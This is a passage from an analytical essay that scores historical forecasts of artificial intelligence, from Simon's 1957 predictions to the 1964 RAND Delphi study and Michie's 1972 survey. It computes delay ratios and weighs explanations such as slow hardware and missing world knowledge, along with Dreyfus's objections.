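Other people's complaints support him. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot and spent a lot of time with Darrach, said many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach described the robot hurrying from office to office, but Raphael said his group was changing computer systems throughout the visit and never showed Darrach anything.

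The article also contains checkable mistakes. It misspells the robot's name, Shakey, as "Shaky" and calls Alan Turing "Ronald". Darrach wrote that the robot could travel around the moon for months without instructions from Earth, collecting rocks and bridging crevices with planks, but one historian of AI says it could barely manage a straight corridor.

Minsky may still have said something of the sort. His own account of what he believed at the time doesn't help much. He recalled agreeing with McCarthy that an intelligent system might take "from four to four hundred years", but the earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing this view dates from 1981. McCarthy made a similar guess in 1977, of five to 500 years, and asked for "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project". The best guide to Minsky's view in 1970 is the estimate he had published three years earlier, "within a generation",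 which is much longer than three to eight years.

A scorer should therefore leave the quotation out. If it were included, it would be at least 48 years late, with a ratio of at least 7.0. That is worse than any broad forecast whose wording is certain, so the field's worst score would come from its least reliable source.

### What AI agents can and can't do

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions as well as answer questions. It receives a goal in ordinary language, chooses an action such as running a program or searching the web, looks at the result and chooses again. This loop is a little like that of GPS. The main difference is that an agent can start from a plain description of a problem and work out for itself which steps are possible and which differences matter. In the 1960s a programmer had to specify these for each of Ernst and Newell's eleven tasks.

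The mathematical results of 2026, such as the proof of VP ≠ VNP, show how far AI can get with little human help. Language models also do more ordinary intellectual work. In 2026 RAND, where Newell and Shaw worked when they built GPS, published *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a long study of AI forecasts. Three language models did most of the drafting, while the human researchers gave direction, checked the facts, and reviewed and revised the text. In 1957 this would have looked like a machine doing the work of a RAND analyst, although people still did the parts of the job that made them responsible for the result.

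Machines still cannot do some intellectual work, or at least nobody has shown that they can. They have not matched professional translators in most of the world's languages, and professional critics do not yet see considerable value in music that they know a computer wrote. People still contribute to some of the most impressive results, as Alpöge did over months of work on the Riemann hypothesis.

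The largest gap is in physical work. Robots weld cars and carry goods around warehouses, but engineers have arranged those places to suit them. Driverless taxis carry passengers in a number of cities, which is harder because the streets are full of other people. No robot can walk into a house it has never seen, find a leaking pipe behind a cupboard and replace it, or spend a day looking after a frail patient or a toddler. Simon's 1960 forecast fails mainly because of jobs like these, and so does Shannon's forecast of something close to a science-fiction robot by 1976. Most of the jobs Simon thought people would keep in 1980 are still mainly human jobs in 2026, especially those that involve rough surroundings or personal contact. The one that has changed most is unstructured problem solving.

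The same jobs explain why the 1957 forecast looks so much better than the 1960 one. Problems "to which the human mind has been applied" include how to fix a pipe, which a language model can explain quite well, though it can't do the repair itself.

### The scores

The table counts whole years from the latest date each forecaster gave, with a generation taken as 30 years for Minsky's forecast. It leaves out his 1961 remark, which no outcome could have proved wrong, and McCarthy's 1963 goal, which was a plan, not a forecast.

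| Forecast | Made | Due | Status in December 2026 | Delay (years) | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, whole range of human problems | 1957 | No date | Partly fulfilled | None | None |
| Good, useful artificial brain | 1959 | 1989 | Fulfilled by 2023 on a lenient reading | 34 | 2.1 |
| Simon, any work a man can do | 1960 | 1980 | Unresolved | At least 46 | At least 3.3 |
| Shannon, close to a science-fiction robot | 1961 | 1976 | Unresolved | At least 50 | At least 4.3 |
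| Good, self-improving machines and explosive science | 1962 | 1978 | Partly fulfilled | At least 48 | At least 4.0 |
| Good, ultraintelligent machine | 1965 | 2000 | Unresolved | At least 26 | At least 1.7 |
| Minsky, few compartments of intellect left | 1967 | 1997 | Partly fulfilled | At least 29 | At least 2.0 |
| Good, ultraintelligent machine | 1970 | 2004 | Unresolved | At least 22 | At least 1.6 |

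The later forecasts have lower ratios mostly because they allowed more time. If Simon's 1960 forecast and Good's 1970 forecast both came true in 2040, Simon's would have taken 4.0 times as long as he allowed and Good's 2.1 times.

Experts still disagree widely about when human-level AI will arrive. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues found that some credible forecasters, including heads of leading AI companies, expected it within one to four years. Prediction markets and models based on computing power gave dates in the 2030s. In the latest large survey of researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the survey a year before. The same researchers gave a median of 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also depends on whether anybody puts the machines to work. Simon made much the same distinction in 1960 between what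 machines could do and what they would do. All these forecasts predate the mathematical results of 2026. Simon's forecast about any human work will come true 47 to 50 years late if the heads of the AI companies are right, and 67 years late if the survey's median for outperforming people is right.

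## Why the forecasts were too early and who doubted them

People usually blame the failed forecasts on slow computers, hard problems or wishful thinking. Each could plausibly explain a single forecast, but it is harder to find one that explains them all. A computer beat the world chess champion about thirty years late, while good general translation took about sixty.

### Too little computing power

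If slow hardware caused the delay, a milestone should have arrived soon after computers became fast enough for the methods people already had. Chess fits this well. In 1957 Alex Bernstein's program for the IBM 704 considered seven moves at each of four plies, or 7 + 49 + 343 + 2,401 = 2,800 positions. That took about eight minutes, which is 5.8 positions a second. Deep Blue searched 200 million a second:

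speed-up = 200,000,000 ÷ 5.8 ≈ 34 million ≈ 2^25

Twenty-five doublings in 39.5 years is one doubling every 19 months. At that pace, machines in November 1967 were only about 80 times as fast as in 1957, and reaching Deep Blue's speed took almost thirty more years.

A better program might have needed less speed, though. Deep Fritz beat Kramnik in 2006 with about eight million positions a second, a twenty-fifth of Deep Blue's rate. That is 4.6 fewer doublings of speed, or about seven years of hardware progress. So if programmers in 1957 had known everything that programmers knew in 2006, a machine could have beaten the champion in about 1990. On this rough estimate, slow hardware explains about 22 of the 29.5 years of delay. It would explain less if the comparison used today's programs, which need to search fewer positions to play equally well.

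Translation was held back by the lack of a working method and of the huge stock of machine-readable text from which the eventual method learned, rather than by slow computers. The 1954 program needed only seconds per sentence, and it would have made the same mistakes on a computer 34 million times as fast. By 1997 machines were fast enough to beat Kasparov at chess, yet general translation stayed poor for another two decades.

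Slow hardware would still have held that method back. Muehlhauser cites an estimate that a Samsung Galaxy S6 phone is 2.9 million times as fast as an IBM 704. If the phone needs one second to translate a sentence with a neural network, a 704 with enough memory would need about 34 days, and training the network takes far more computation than using it. Faster computers would therefore have brought the chess milestone forward by decades but done almost nothing for Dostert without a new method.

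The optimists didn't think computer speed was the main problem. Minsky said in 1961 that an IBM 704 with a larger memory might be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, although he doubted it.

### Too many possibilities

The forecasters knew that the possibilities multiply quickly with each step ahead, and heuristic search was their answer to this problem. They were wrong to expect that they would soon find rules of thumb good enough to discard nearly all the possibilities and keep the right ones.

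Newell recognized in 1955 that a chess program would waste most of its time if it always considered giving up its queen, but would miss some brilliant moves if it never did. He suggested that the program consider such sacrifices occasionally, at random. Dreyfus objected that it should consider them when the position makes them relevant, but nobody knew how to write that as a rule.

Early results in logic also gave reason to doubt forecasts that depended on heuristic search, which is guided by rules of thumb. The Logic Theorist, which used this method, had proved 38 of 52 theorems. The logician Hao Wang wrote a program without rules of thumb that proved all 52 in less than five minutes. Dreyfus reported in 1965 that programs without rules of thumb had done at least as well in every comparison made so far.

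Exponential growth therefore explains much of the delay in chess and probably in theorem proving. It explains less of the delay in music. The Illiac could produce as much acceptable counterpoint as anyone wanted, but it could not identify the pieces worth hearing.

### Missing knowledge of the world

If the machines mainly lacked knowledge of the world, they should have succeeded first at tasks that don't require it, and they did succeed at chess before translation. Bar-Hillel's toy box example showed what a translator has to know, and Shannon wrote in 1963 that first-rate translation would require "some primitive notion, at least, of the meaning".

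Dreyfus's example was betting on horses. A program could consider each horse's age, jockey and past results, and might do better than the average gambler. But a race occasionally depends on whether a horse is allergic to goldenrod, or whether the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. Nobody can list all such facts in advance, and a program that checked a very long list before every race would never finish.

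Lack of knowledge explains the delay in theorem proving less well. A proof requires no everyday facts about playpens or jockeys, yet the forecast, read most literally, came true only in 2026, after good translation had arrived. The early programs arguably lacked knowledge of mathematics, and the model that disproved the unit distance conjecture did draw on a great deal of it. But if "knowledge" can mean whatever a program lacks, the explanation can't predict failures, because it fits all of them.

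Missing knowledge helps explain why the broadest forecasts were too early, because much of what people know is perceptual and physical skill that they hardly notice using. Mitchell quotes Simon's view that everything of interest in cognition takes longer than a tenth of a second, about the time it takes to recognise one's mother. Somebody who believes that will underestimate the work of a plumber or a nurse. Even reading print proved harder than expected. In August 1957 the translation researcher Erwin Reifler predicted that a device would be able to read a whole page at a glance within about two years. Six years later Anthony Oettinger, who led Harvard's translation research, expected such machines to manage only very uniform material, such as ordinary typescript.

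### Chess as the core of intelligence

The methods of the first champion chess program did not work on other problems, even with modest changes, as they should have if the early researchers were right that playing great chess was the key to intelligence. Good translation came from quite different methods.

This belief helps to explain why Simon could move so easily, in the same talk, from a chess champion to the whole range of human problems, but it can't explain why the chess date was wrong. A related belief may have affected that date. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, most of the first researchers thought they would find out how people think within years. Anyone who expected to learn a grandmaster's methods that soon had no reason to put the date off until a machine could search 200 million positions a second.

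### A first success taken for a first step

Dreyfus found that game playing, problem solving and translation had all followed the same pattern of early success on easy cases, then high hopes, then unexpected difficulty. Herbert Gelernter's geometry program, for example, proved some school theorems. In 1960 he wrote that few experts would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years later, but no machine was doing so by then.

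The AI researchers Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that, by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward the moon.

Translation supports him, since the Georgetown team soon abandoned the coding that had made the 1954 demonstration work. Chess doesn't, because programs went from a beginner's rating to a champion's by searching deeper with much the same procedure, so the first weak programs really were a first step. When Mac Hack played its first tournament in 1967, it lost four games and drew one. According to an article on the blog of CASTAC, a group of anthropologists who study technology, members of MIT's AI laboratory saw this as a step toward a true thinking machine. Their mistake was to expect a thinking machine from work that led to Deep Blue, a chess computer.

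Nobody could have told the two cases apart from the results in 1965. Chess programs seemed as stuck as translation programs, and Dreyfus treated both as examples of the same thing.

### Incentives to promise

Perhaps the forecasters didn't believe their own dates. Patrick Winston, who directed MIT's AI laboratory, said in 1982 that when money was scarce, researchers had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". If such exaggeration was the main reason the forecasts were too early, they should have been bolder in public than in technical papers, and people should have been unwilling to back them with their own money.

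The first prediction has some support, since Newell's 1955 paper was far more cautious than the banquet speech he helped to write two years later. The second fits the evidence badly. McCarthy and Papert were evidently sincere, because each bet £250 of his own money against Levy, and both lost.

Incentives probably had more influence on which opinions were published. Muehlhauser points out that most early publications contain no predictions about how fast the field would progress, and that sceptical researchers may have had less reason to write about the subject. If so, the famous forecasts exaggerate the optimism of the field as a whole, though not that of Simon or Minsky.

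### Shannon and Pierce

At a panel discussion in 1961, Shannon described a chart by his friend Ed Moore. Moore had placed people who saw computers as glorified slide rules on the far right, people who thought computers were already close to thinking on the far left, and Shannon slightly left of centre.

Shannon argued that a computer can imitate any machine that somebody can describe in complete detail, but nobody could describe the brain that way, and imitation is usually slow. The brain also seemed to be wired partly at random, used many parts at once, and kept working when some of them failed. He suspected that translation and pattern recognition needed a new type of computer, in which no component had a simple job that anyone could name. He thought small enough components would almost certainly exist within ten years. The hard part was knowing how to design such a machine, which might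 require "very penetrating insights".

This was a very good forecast with one mistake. Neural networks do spread each function over many parts, but they turned out to be a new kind of program that runs on digital computers.

In 1963 Shannon compared AI research to drilling for oil, with "many dry holes, a few gushers, but mostly unfinished drilling". He expected remarkable advances from heuristic programming in ten or twenty years, but nothing spectacular from simulated nerve cells in that time without a breakthrough in neurophysiology. The largest simulations had a few thousand cells, and he estimated that the brain had ten billion, about a ninth of the modern figure.

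The forecast of a science-fiction robot within 10 or 15 years comes from the CBS television program *The Thinking Machine*. The speaker appears in the transcript only as "Scientist 2", but Mitchell identifies him as Shannon. If she is right, he sounded more optimistic on television than among colleagues. The two views don't quite contradict each other, because a robot can resemble one from a film without being smarter than people.

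John Pierce, who later chaired the ALPAC committee, spoke at the same panel. He began by admitting he was no expert on computers, then described what AI programs could not do. McCarthy called this picture "almost completely false" because it was static and relied on the computers of the day. Pierce answered that he was "not at all converted" and went through McCarthy's points one by one.

Minsky then offered to bet that a properly programmed 704 could read printed letters faster than a person, and that eventually it could read handwriting faster too. "How long do we have to wait?" Pierce asked. "Will I live so long?" He lived until 2002, by which time computers other than the 704 could read print faster than people. Pierce had identified a weakness in Minsky's bets, which had no dates. He also recalled the head of NASA saying on television that the agency was going step by step, with every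 step "based on the next".

Other informed people gave wide ranges. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider cited an Air Force study's estimate that machines alone would do no militarily significant thinking before 1980. Licklider hoped people and computers would work together in the meantime. He allowed five years to develop this partnership and 15 to use it, then added that the 15 might be 10 or 500.

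### What Dreyfus argued

Brey (2001) recounts that RAND hired Dreyfus through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist there, to evaluate the research that Newell and Simon led. Dreyfus concluded that they had shown how computers could solve certain kinds of problem but were on the wrong track about intelligence.

He mainly disputed the assumption that people think in separate, definite steps, as a program does, even when they don't notice the steps. He described three abilities that seemed to work differently.

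Dreyfus called the first of these "fringe consciousness." A chess player thinking aloud said he noticed that his opponent's rook had no defender, and then worked out how to attack it. Programs imitated only the second step. Dreyfus thought the look of the whole board had drawn the player's attention to the rook. A person considers fewer than a hundred positions before a move, so he argued that the player could not have found the rook by checking every piece in turn.

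People can also tell what is essential to a problem. To let the General Problem Solver plan, Newell and his colleagues first sorted its twelve rules of logic into eight that made large changes to a formula and four that made small ones. Dreyfus argued that this sorting was the real insight, and that the programmers had supplied it before the program ran.

The third ability is tolerance of ambiguity. "Stand near me" can mean a few inches when said to a child in a crowd and a mile when said to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos. The listener makes the phrase only as precise as the situation requires.

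Dreyfus accepted that a computer can in principle simulate anything physical, including the brain, but said this proved much less than people thought. Simulating a brain would not show whether people think in steps. A computer can calculate how a chemical solution settles into equilibrium, even though the solution itself doesn't calculate anything. In practice, he added, nobody knew the equations for the brain, and solving them would take far too long.

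He then divided intelligent activity into four areas and judged how far digital computers could go in each.

| Area | Examples | Dreyfus's view in 1965 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Memory games, word-for-word dictionaries | Programmable | Achieved |
| Simple formal systems | Noughts and crosses, checkers, elementary logic | Programmable | Achieved |
| Complex formal systems | Chess, Go, harder mathematics | Programmable only to a small extent | Machines beat the champions and prove major theorems |
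| Everyday, informal activity | Riddles, natural language, distorted patterns | Out of reach | Achieved in large part |

### Where Dreyfus was right and where he failed

Dreyfus was mostly right about the programs of his time. Their rules of thumb were poor, people did much of the setting up of problems, and translation had stalled for the reasons he gave. He also recommended that people and computers work together. He wrote that a chess player who could ask a machine to check variations would be "a formidable opponent", and Kasparov played a match of this kind in 1998.

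Dreyfus went wrong when he extended his criticism from existing programs to digital computers themselves. He held that a digital computer needs unambiguous information and therefore can't cope with ambiguous language. A language model also runs in discrete steps, but it stores what it has learned in billions of numbers, and no single number has to stand for a definite fact or rule. Dreyfus quoted Bar-Hillel's remark that good translation would require programs that learn, which is how machines eventually succeeded, but he dismissed the idea because learning a language seemed to require the same human abilities that programs lacked.

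Muehlhauser defends Dreyfus in part. Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed by the methods of the 1960s, and many of his claims hold up if read that way. But he also wrote that the boundary "may be near" and looked to "non-digital automata" in the long run, so it is hard to read him as objecting only to those methods.

In *Alchemy and AI*, lecture notes on Dreyfus's report, Wollowski (2024) judged that neural networks outperformed people in three of the four fields where Dreyfus had found stagnation. The exception was problem solving, and the 2026 proofs have since made it less of an exception.

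Dreyfus's best-known embarrassment was losing a game of chess to the program Mac Hack in 1967, which Ingram Braun's *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017) recalls. Dreyfus called himself a rank amateur, so his loss is weak evidence of the program's strength. *MacHack Attack*, an article on Chess.com, repeats the story that he said no program could beat even a ten-year-old. His report made the narrower claim that no program could yet play even amateur chess, and recorded that Newell, Shaw and Simon's program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in October 1960.

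He may have described the programs of 1965 accurately, but he had also presented five years without improvement as a sign that the field was nearing its limit, and within two years a program beat him. Papert accused him of treating his own inability to imagine an algorithm as evidence that none existed, and on chess that criticism was fair.

### Could a careful outsider have known?

In 2016, Muehlhauser considered what he would have believed at the time. He thought that if he had studied the question for fewer than 15 hours, mostly by talking to people like Simon and Minsky, he might well have accepted their optimism. If he had spent more than 40 hours and seriously tried to estimate the pace of progress, he thought he would probably have agreed more with Shannon and Pierce, especially once he could read Dreyfus.

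There was evidence at the time that the forecasts were too early. In December 1962 Newell himself wrote that most of the problems in organising programs such as GPS remained at least partly unsolved. Anyone who asked about the chess program could have learned that a ten-year-old had beaten it.

But Muehlhauser read Dreyfus's report knowing what had happened since, and he admits that he can never know how it would have read otherwise. Long-range forecasting also had more prestige in the 1960s, and the best studies of how badly experts do at it came decades later. Unlike Muehlhauser, Armstrong and colleagues argue that, by all reasonable measures, the predictions for the Dartmouth workshop should have been more reliable than those of an outsider like Dreyfus, though the reverse happened.

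An outsider would also have had to choose among the sceptics, without the hindsight that makes Dreyfus look like an easy pick over the librarian Mortimer Taube. In 1961 Taube argued that a theorem of Gödel's ruled out machine intelligence. Muehlhauser, looking back, still found Taube's book unpersuasive.

How well Dreyfus's doubts hold up also depends on when you judge them. In 2016 computers still handled language badly, so his doubts about it looked better than they do today. I think a diligent reader in 1965 could have seen that ten years was too short. I doubt that anyone could have worked out from the same evidence whether the right figure was thirty years or sixty, and Dreyfus didn't offer one.

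### Simon's defence

Simon never accepted that the predictions had failed. In his 1998 exchange with Rapaport, he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and joked about his willingness to repeat them: "Some people never seem to learn."

By 1998 Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov, EQP had solved the Robbins problem, an audience had mistaken a computer's piece for Bach, and many psychologists described the mind as an information processor. Read leniently, Simon's forecasts about what computers would do had largely come true. Dreyfus was more accurate about the following ten years, but much less so about the following sixty.

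Simon also defended his forecasts to Berliner by arguing that such forecasts help a field reach its goals. He compared his own to Leonardo da Vinci's drawings of human flight. According to Berliner's memoir on the Chessprogramming wiki, Simon was content to let later judges decide how scientific the forecasts were.

It is hard to tell whether the chess forecast influenced the field. Berliner, who had laughed at it, began writing a chess program because Greenblatt's work had encouraged him. But when he met Simon in 1967, Simon urged him to visit Carnegie Mellon, and Berliner enrolled there two years later. In this case, Simon helped computer chess by recruiting a good programmer rather than through his forecast.

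Even a forecast that inspires people should be scored as a belief if the forecaster presented it as one, because no prediction could fail if forecasters could relabel it as a goal after missing the date. Unlike Leonardo's drawings, Simon's four forecasts had due dates. The extracts in Conversable Economist show that he called them predictions and justified them by "the speed with which research in this field is progressing". He was giving evidence for a belief, and a listener planning a business or a research budget would have taken it that way.

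A goal can be useful even when the date set for it was badly wrong. Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism* (2019), a commentary on Bellman's reply to Simon and Newell, sensibly argues that optimism can get people to attempt big problems. But it warns that it is dangerous to fix long-term plans or reorganise institutions on the assumption that they will succeed on time.

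## Building a sample not chosen for its failures

The forecasts of Simon, Minsky and Good are famous partly because they failed, so they are a poor guide to how well the field as a whole could forecast. Fairer samples come from whole sets of expectations recorded before anyone knew which would come true. RAND questioned panels of experts in 1963 and 1964, two futurists published a list of a hundred innovations in 1967, and a 1972 survey asked 67 computer scientists about human-level AI.

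### Why famous quotations are a poor sample

Suppose a hundred researchers each guess how long a milestone will take, and it takes 40 years. Half of them guess too low and half too high, so the group has no overall bias. But if later writers quote only the ten who guessed ten years or less, every quoted forecast will have a delay ratio of at least 4. Bold forecasts are more fun to quote, and cautious researchers seldom published a date at all.

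Simon (sometimes with Newell), Good and Minsky made 13 of the 16 best-known forecasts from 1954 to 1970. Six of those were Simon's, and if he was simply an optimistic man, they reflect his temperament more than anything about AI.

A larger collection can have the same problem. Muehlhauser sorted 65 published forecasts of human-level AI, or something like it, by who had made them. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists who met through mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that one man, Alexander Kruel, conducted in 2011 and 2012. Together these make up 71% of the collection. It began as a project of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which one of the futurists had co-founded, and most of Kruel's interviews appeared on a website that the institute had created. The people who assembled the collection may have just gathered the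 forecasts that were easiest for them to find. While reading for his study, Muehlhauser found several that they had missed.

The collection contains only three forecasts from 1971 to 1992, although the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. All three were estimates of when computers would match the brain's computing power. Muehlhauser thinks the excitement of the 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's decisions in one narrow field. If he is right, people who assume that researchers promised human-level machines in every decade are mistaken.

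### The RAND study of 1964

The best early sample comes from Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964), which used the Delphi method. In this method, experts answer questionnaires in several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. They never meet, so nobody can sway the others by being famous or loud.

Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half were RAND employees or consultants. The largest professional groups were engineers, physical scientists and mathematicians, and the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke also took part. There were six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each went through four rounds, about two months apart. For the panels on science and automation, the process was roughly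 this:

1. Members proposed developments that might happen in the next 50 years.
2. They estimated how likely each development was in each of several periods. From these answers, Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which each member gave it a 50% chance.
3. They told the members where most of them agreed, and asked anyone who disagreed to explain why.
4. Members saw the majority's opinion and the minority's reasons on the unsettled items, then gave their final dates.

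The published date for each item is the median of the years by which the panel's members gave it a 50% chance of arriving. About half the items should therefore arrive late, even if the panel has perfect judgement.

The study had weaknesses, which its report describes openly. Many questions were ambiguous, and some required a single date for something that would happen gradually. Membership also kept changing. Of the automation panel's members, 42% answered only one round and 15% answered all four, so an apparent change of mind might only mean that different people had replied. Newell and Shaw had also done their early work at RAND, so some panellists may have come to share their optimism.

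The final list of 25 items also omits some ideas the panel considered. The second questionnaire on automation mentioned pocket-size high-speed computers, a phonetic typewriter (one that types what it hears) and a permanent phone number for each person. All three now look like good ideas, but Gordon and Helmer dropped them without knowing how they would turn out, so they were not selecting forecasts for having failed. A more basic limit is that experts can list only what they can imagine, so a list like this will contain developments that arrived later than forecast and some that arrived earlier, but never an invention that took everyone by surprise.

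#### How the question about machine intelligence changed

The automation panel first estimated when computers would become the most significant intelligence on earth. The median answer was about 2030, and at least a quarter of the answers were "never". In the next round, the question was about a machine that "comprehends" standard IQ tests and scores above 150, and the median fell to 1995. In the last round, Gordon and Helmer explained that "comprehends" meant only that the machine could answer questions printed in English, perhaps with diagrams. The median fell to 1990, and half the answers lay between 1984 and 2000.

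Gordon and Helmer present this as a success for clear wording. The last change did succeed in that way, but the first replaced the original milestone with a much easier one. A machine can do brilliantly on IQ tests long before it is the most significant intelligence on the planet. The discarded answer is more interesting today than the published one, because in it a panel of experts in 1963 expected machines to overtake people in about 2030. Simon had said that machines would be able to do any human work by 1980, and Good had guessed 1978 for machines that improve themselves.

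### How the automation items turned out

The report gives some medians as numbers and shows the rest only as bars on a chart. The dates below for translators, household robots and self-steering cars are read from those bars, so they may be slightly off. They fit the printed order of the items, which runs from the earliest median to the latest. For instance, grammatical translation is listed between an air traffic item dated 1974 and automatic management decisions, dated 1979. For legal searches and home-printed newspapers, the table gives a range set by the dates of neighbouring items in the list.

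Delays run from the median date, and ratios count from 1964.

| Item | Median | Reached | Delay (years) | Delay ratio | Reason for the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated legal searches | 1974–1978 | 1973 | −1 to −5 | 0.6–0.9 | The Lexis service let lawyers search the text of court decisions |
| Language translators | 1972 | 1980s | 8–17 | 2.0–3.1 | Large organisations used them for technical documents |
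| Translators with correct grammar | 1978 | 2016 | 38 | 3.7 | Neural networks made translations fluent |
| Automatic management decisions in industrial and national planning | 1979 | Unresolved | At least 47 | At least 4.1 | Firms automate routine choices, but governments do not leave national planning to machines |
| Robots for housework, refuse collection and similar jobs | 1988 | Unresolved | At least 38 | At least 2.6 | Robot vacuum cleaners are common but do one chore |
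| A score above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | 2025 or 2026 | 35–36 | 2.3–2.4 | Language models can answer both written questions and diagrams |
| Self-steering cars | 2002 | 2020 | 18 | 1.5 | Waymo opened a taxi service without drivers to the public in Phoenix |
| Newspapers printed at home | 2002–2010 | About 1995 | −7 to −15 | 0.7–0.8 | Newspapers went online, and readers could print them |
| A brain–computer link that extends intelligence | 2010 | Unresolved | At least 16 | At least 1.3 | Implants help some paralysed people control a cursor, but make nobody cleverer |

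Some of these dates are debatable. The first translation item sets no standard of quality, but rough translation systems were already coming into service in 1964, so the panel on science presumably meant something better. The IQ date is an estimate, because only about one person in 2,300 scores above 150 on the usual scale, few tests measure that range well, and the test questions may be in the models' training data. An error of a year or two there would hardly change the ratio. The full item on cars also includes automated highways, which nobody has built on any scale.

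The median ratio for the nine items is between 2 and about 3, however the three unresolved ones turn out. That is bad, but better than the ratio of about 4 for the 1957 chess forecast and nearly 7 for the theorem forecast. The nine are still a selection, because they leave out items that are hard to date, such as sophisticated teaching machines and the automated interpretation of medical symptoms. Researchers had built limited versions of both by the 1970s, so a lenient scorer who included them would get a lower median.

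The study also lets us check the panels' confidence, which isn't possible for Simon's talk. Three of the panels, including science and automation, gave the years by which they thought an event had a 50% and a 90% chance of happening. For events with a median no later than 2000, the wait for 90% was typically 1.8 times the wait for 50%. If the experts had judged their uncertainty well, about one item in ten would have taken longer than 1.8 times its median wait. Six of the nine items in the table had medians before 2000, and five of those six took longer than this. Even with so few items, this is strong evidence of overconfidence.

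The panel also got the order wrong. It expected robots to clean houses by 1988, cars to steer themselves by 2002, and people to print newspapers at home only after that. The two items that came early involve storing text and sending it to people who want it, while the late ones need a machine to understand language, see, or use something like hands.

RAND looked back at the study in Bauman (2020), *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*. Bauman correctly lists language translators among the predictions that came true, but leaves out that the panels had expected them in the 1970s. An informal list of hits and misses hides such delays. Bauman also attributes the idea of controlling gravity to one panellist, but a whole panel voted on it, and their median date was later this century.

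### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists a hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how Richard Albright scored the list in 2002. Eight experts from industry and universities rated each forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 (one that left them wondering what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking). Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% met that standard.

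That rule is fairly strict. If five judges gave a forecast a 2 (it had come true) and three gave it a 3 ("not yet"), the average would be 2.4 and the forecast would fail, although most judges thought it had come true. The judges also differed widely in how many forecasts they passed. They agreed most on concrete items, such as satellite broadcasts direct to people's homes, and least on vague ones, such as new techniques for keeping fit.

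Two of the four best-rated forecasts were about computing. They predicted the pervasive use of computers in business and cheap, high-capacity communication around the world. The four worst included human hibernation, which appeared twice, and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. The two computing successes provide little evidence about forecasts of AI, because they concerned the spread of computers and networks and didn't require a machine to understand anything.

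How far 45% falls short depends on how many of the hundred innovations Kahn and Wiener expected to happen. They wrote that a responsible person could argue for "a great likelihood" of each one, and that they would probably agree in 90 to 95% of cases. This could mean that they expected 90 to 95 to happen, or only that they thought 90 to 95 had a good chance. Muehlhauser settles on the first meaning because the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener called even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". The odds on those were therefore at most five to one in favour, a probability of 5 ÷ 6, or 83%. If every item on the main list was more likely than that, at least 83 of them should have come true.

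The list was overconfident even under the milder meaning. If Kahn and Wiener thought that only 90 of the items had a great likelihood, and that this meant a chance of just 65%, they should still have expected about 59 successes (0.65 × 90), not 45. Overconfidence was clearly not limited to AI researchers.

A large sample doesn't correct for mechanical scoring. A study commissioned by Open Philanthropy treated each of several hundred old long-range forecasts as a claim about when something would first happen. One forecast from 1975 described the antennas that deep-space communication stations would have in 1985. The study marked it wrong by 13 years because the stations already had those antennas in 1972, even though the forecaster had correctly predicted that the antennas would not change.

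### What 67 researchers expected in 1972

In 1973 Donald Michie, who had taken half of Levy's chess bet, published a survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. It asked when computing systems would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. Muehlhauser gives the results: 27% expected this within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. (The figures add up to 101% because of rounding.)

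Nobody had built such a system by 1992 or by 2022, so the first two groups were too early. The last group was right, whether or not language models have since reached adult level. If the answers in the middle group were spread evenly over its 30 years, the median expectation was about 42 years, or 2014. That is at least 12 years too early by the strict standard, a ratio of at least 1.3. The error is much smaller than that of any broad forecast due before 1980.

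The survey also gives a rough idea of how typical the famous optimists were. Minsky said in 1967 that people would substantially solve the problem within a generation, which means by about 1997, or 25 years after the survey. On the same assumption about the middle group, the share who agreed with a date that early was

27% + (5 ÷ 30) × 32% ≈ 32%

About a third of the field was as optimistic as Minsky, so he was more hopeful than most of his colleagues, but his view was not a fringe one. Simon's date of 1980 was only eight years away by then. At most 27% of researchers can have expected success that soon, and the true figure was probably much lower, because the 27% includes everyone who expected it by 1992.

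This comparison is a little unfair to Simon. By 1972 the ALPAC report had come out and his own ten-year forecasts had failed, so people had reasons for caution that they lacked in 1960. Nobody seems to have asked the 67 experts how sure they were. Muehlhauser knew of no other expert survey on human-level AI until 2005, so for more than thirty years the record consists mostly of what individuals chose to say.

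In the same year as Michie's survey, Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) presented its results more clearly in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* and ran their own Delphi study of more specific forecasts. They asked specialists when various hypothetical AI products would exist as prototypes and when they would be on sale. These forecasts are probably the best ones to score next to extend the record, since they are specific to AI and come from people who worked in the field.

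### Did AI run later than other technologies?

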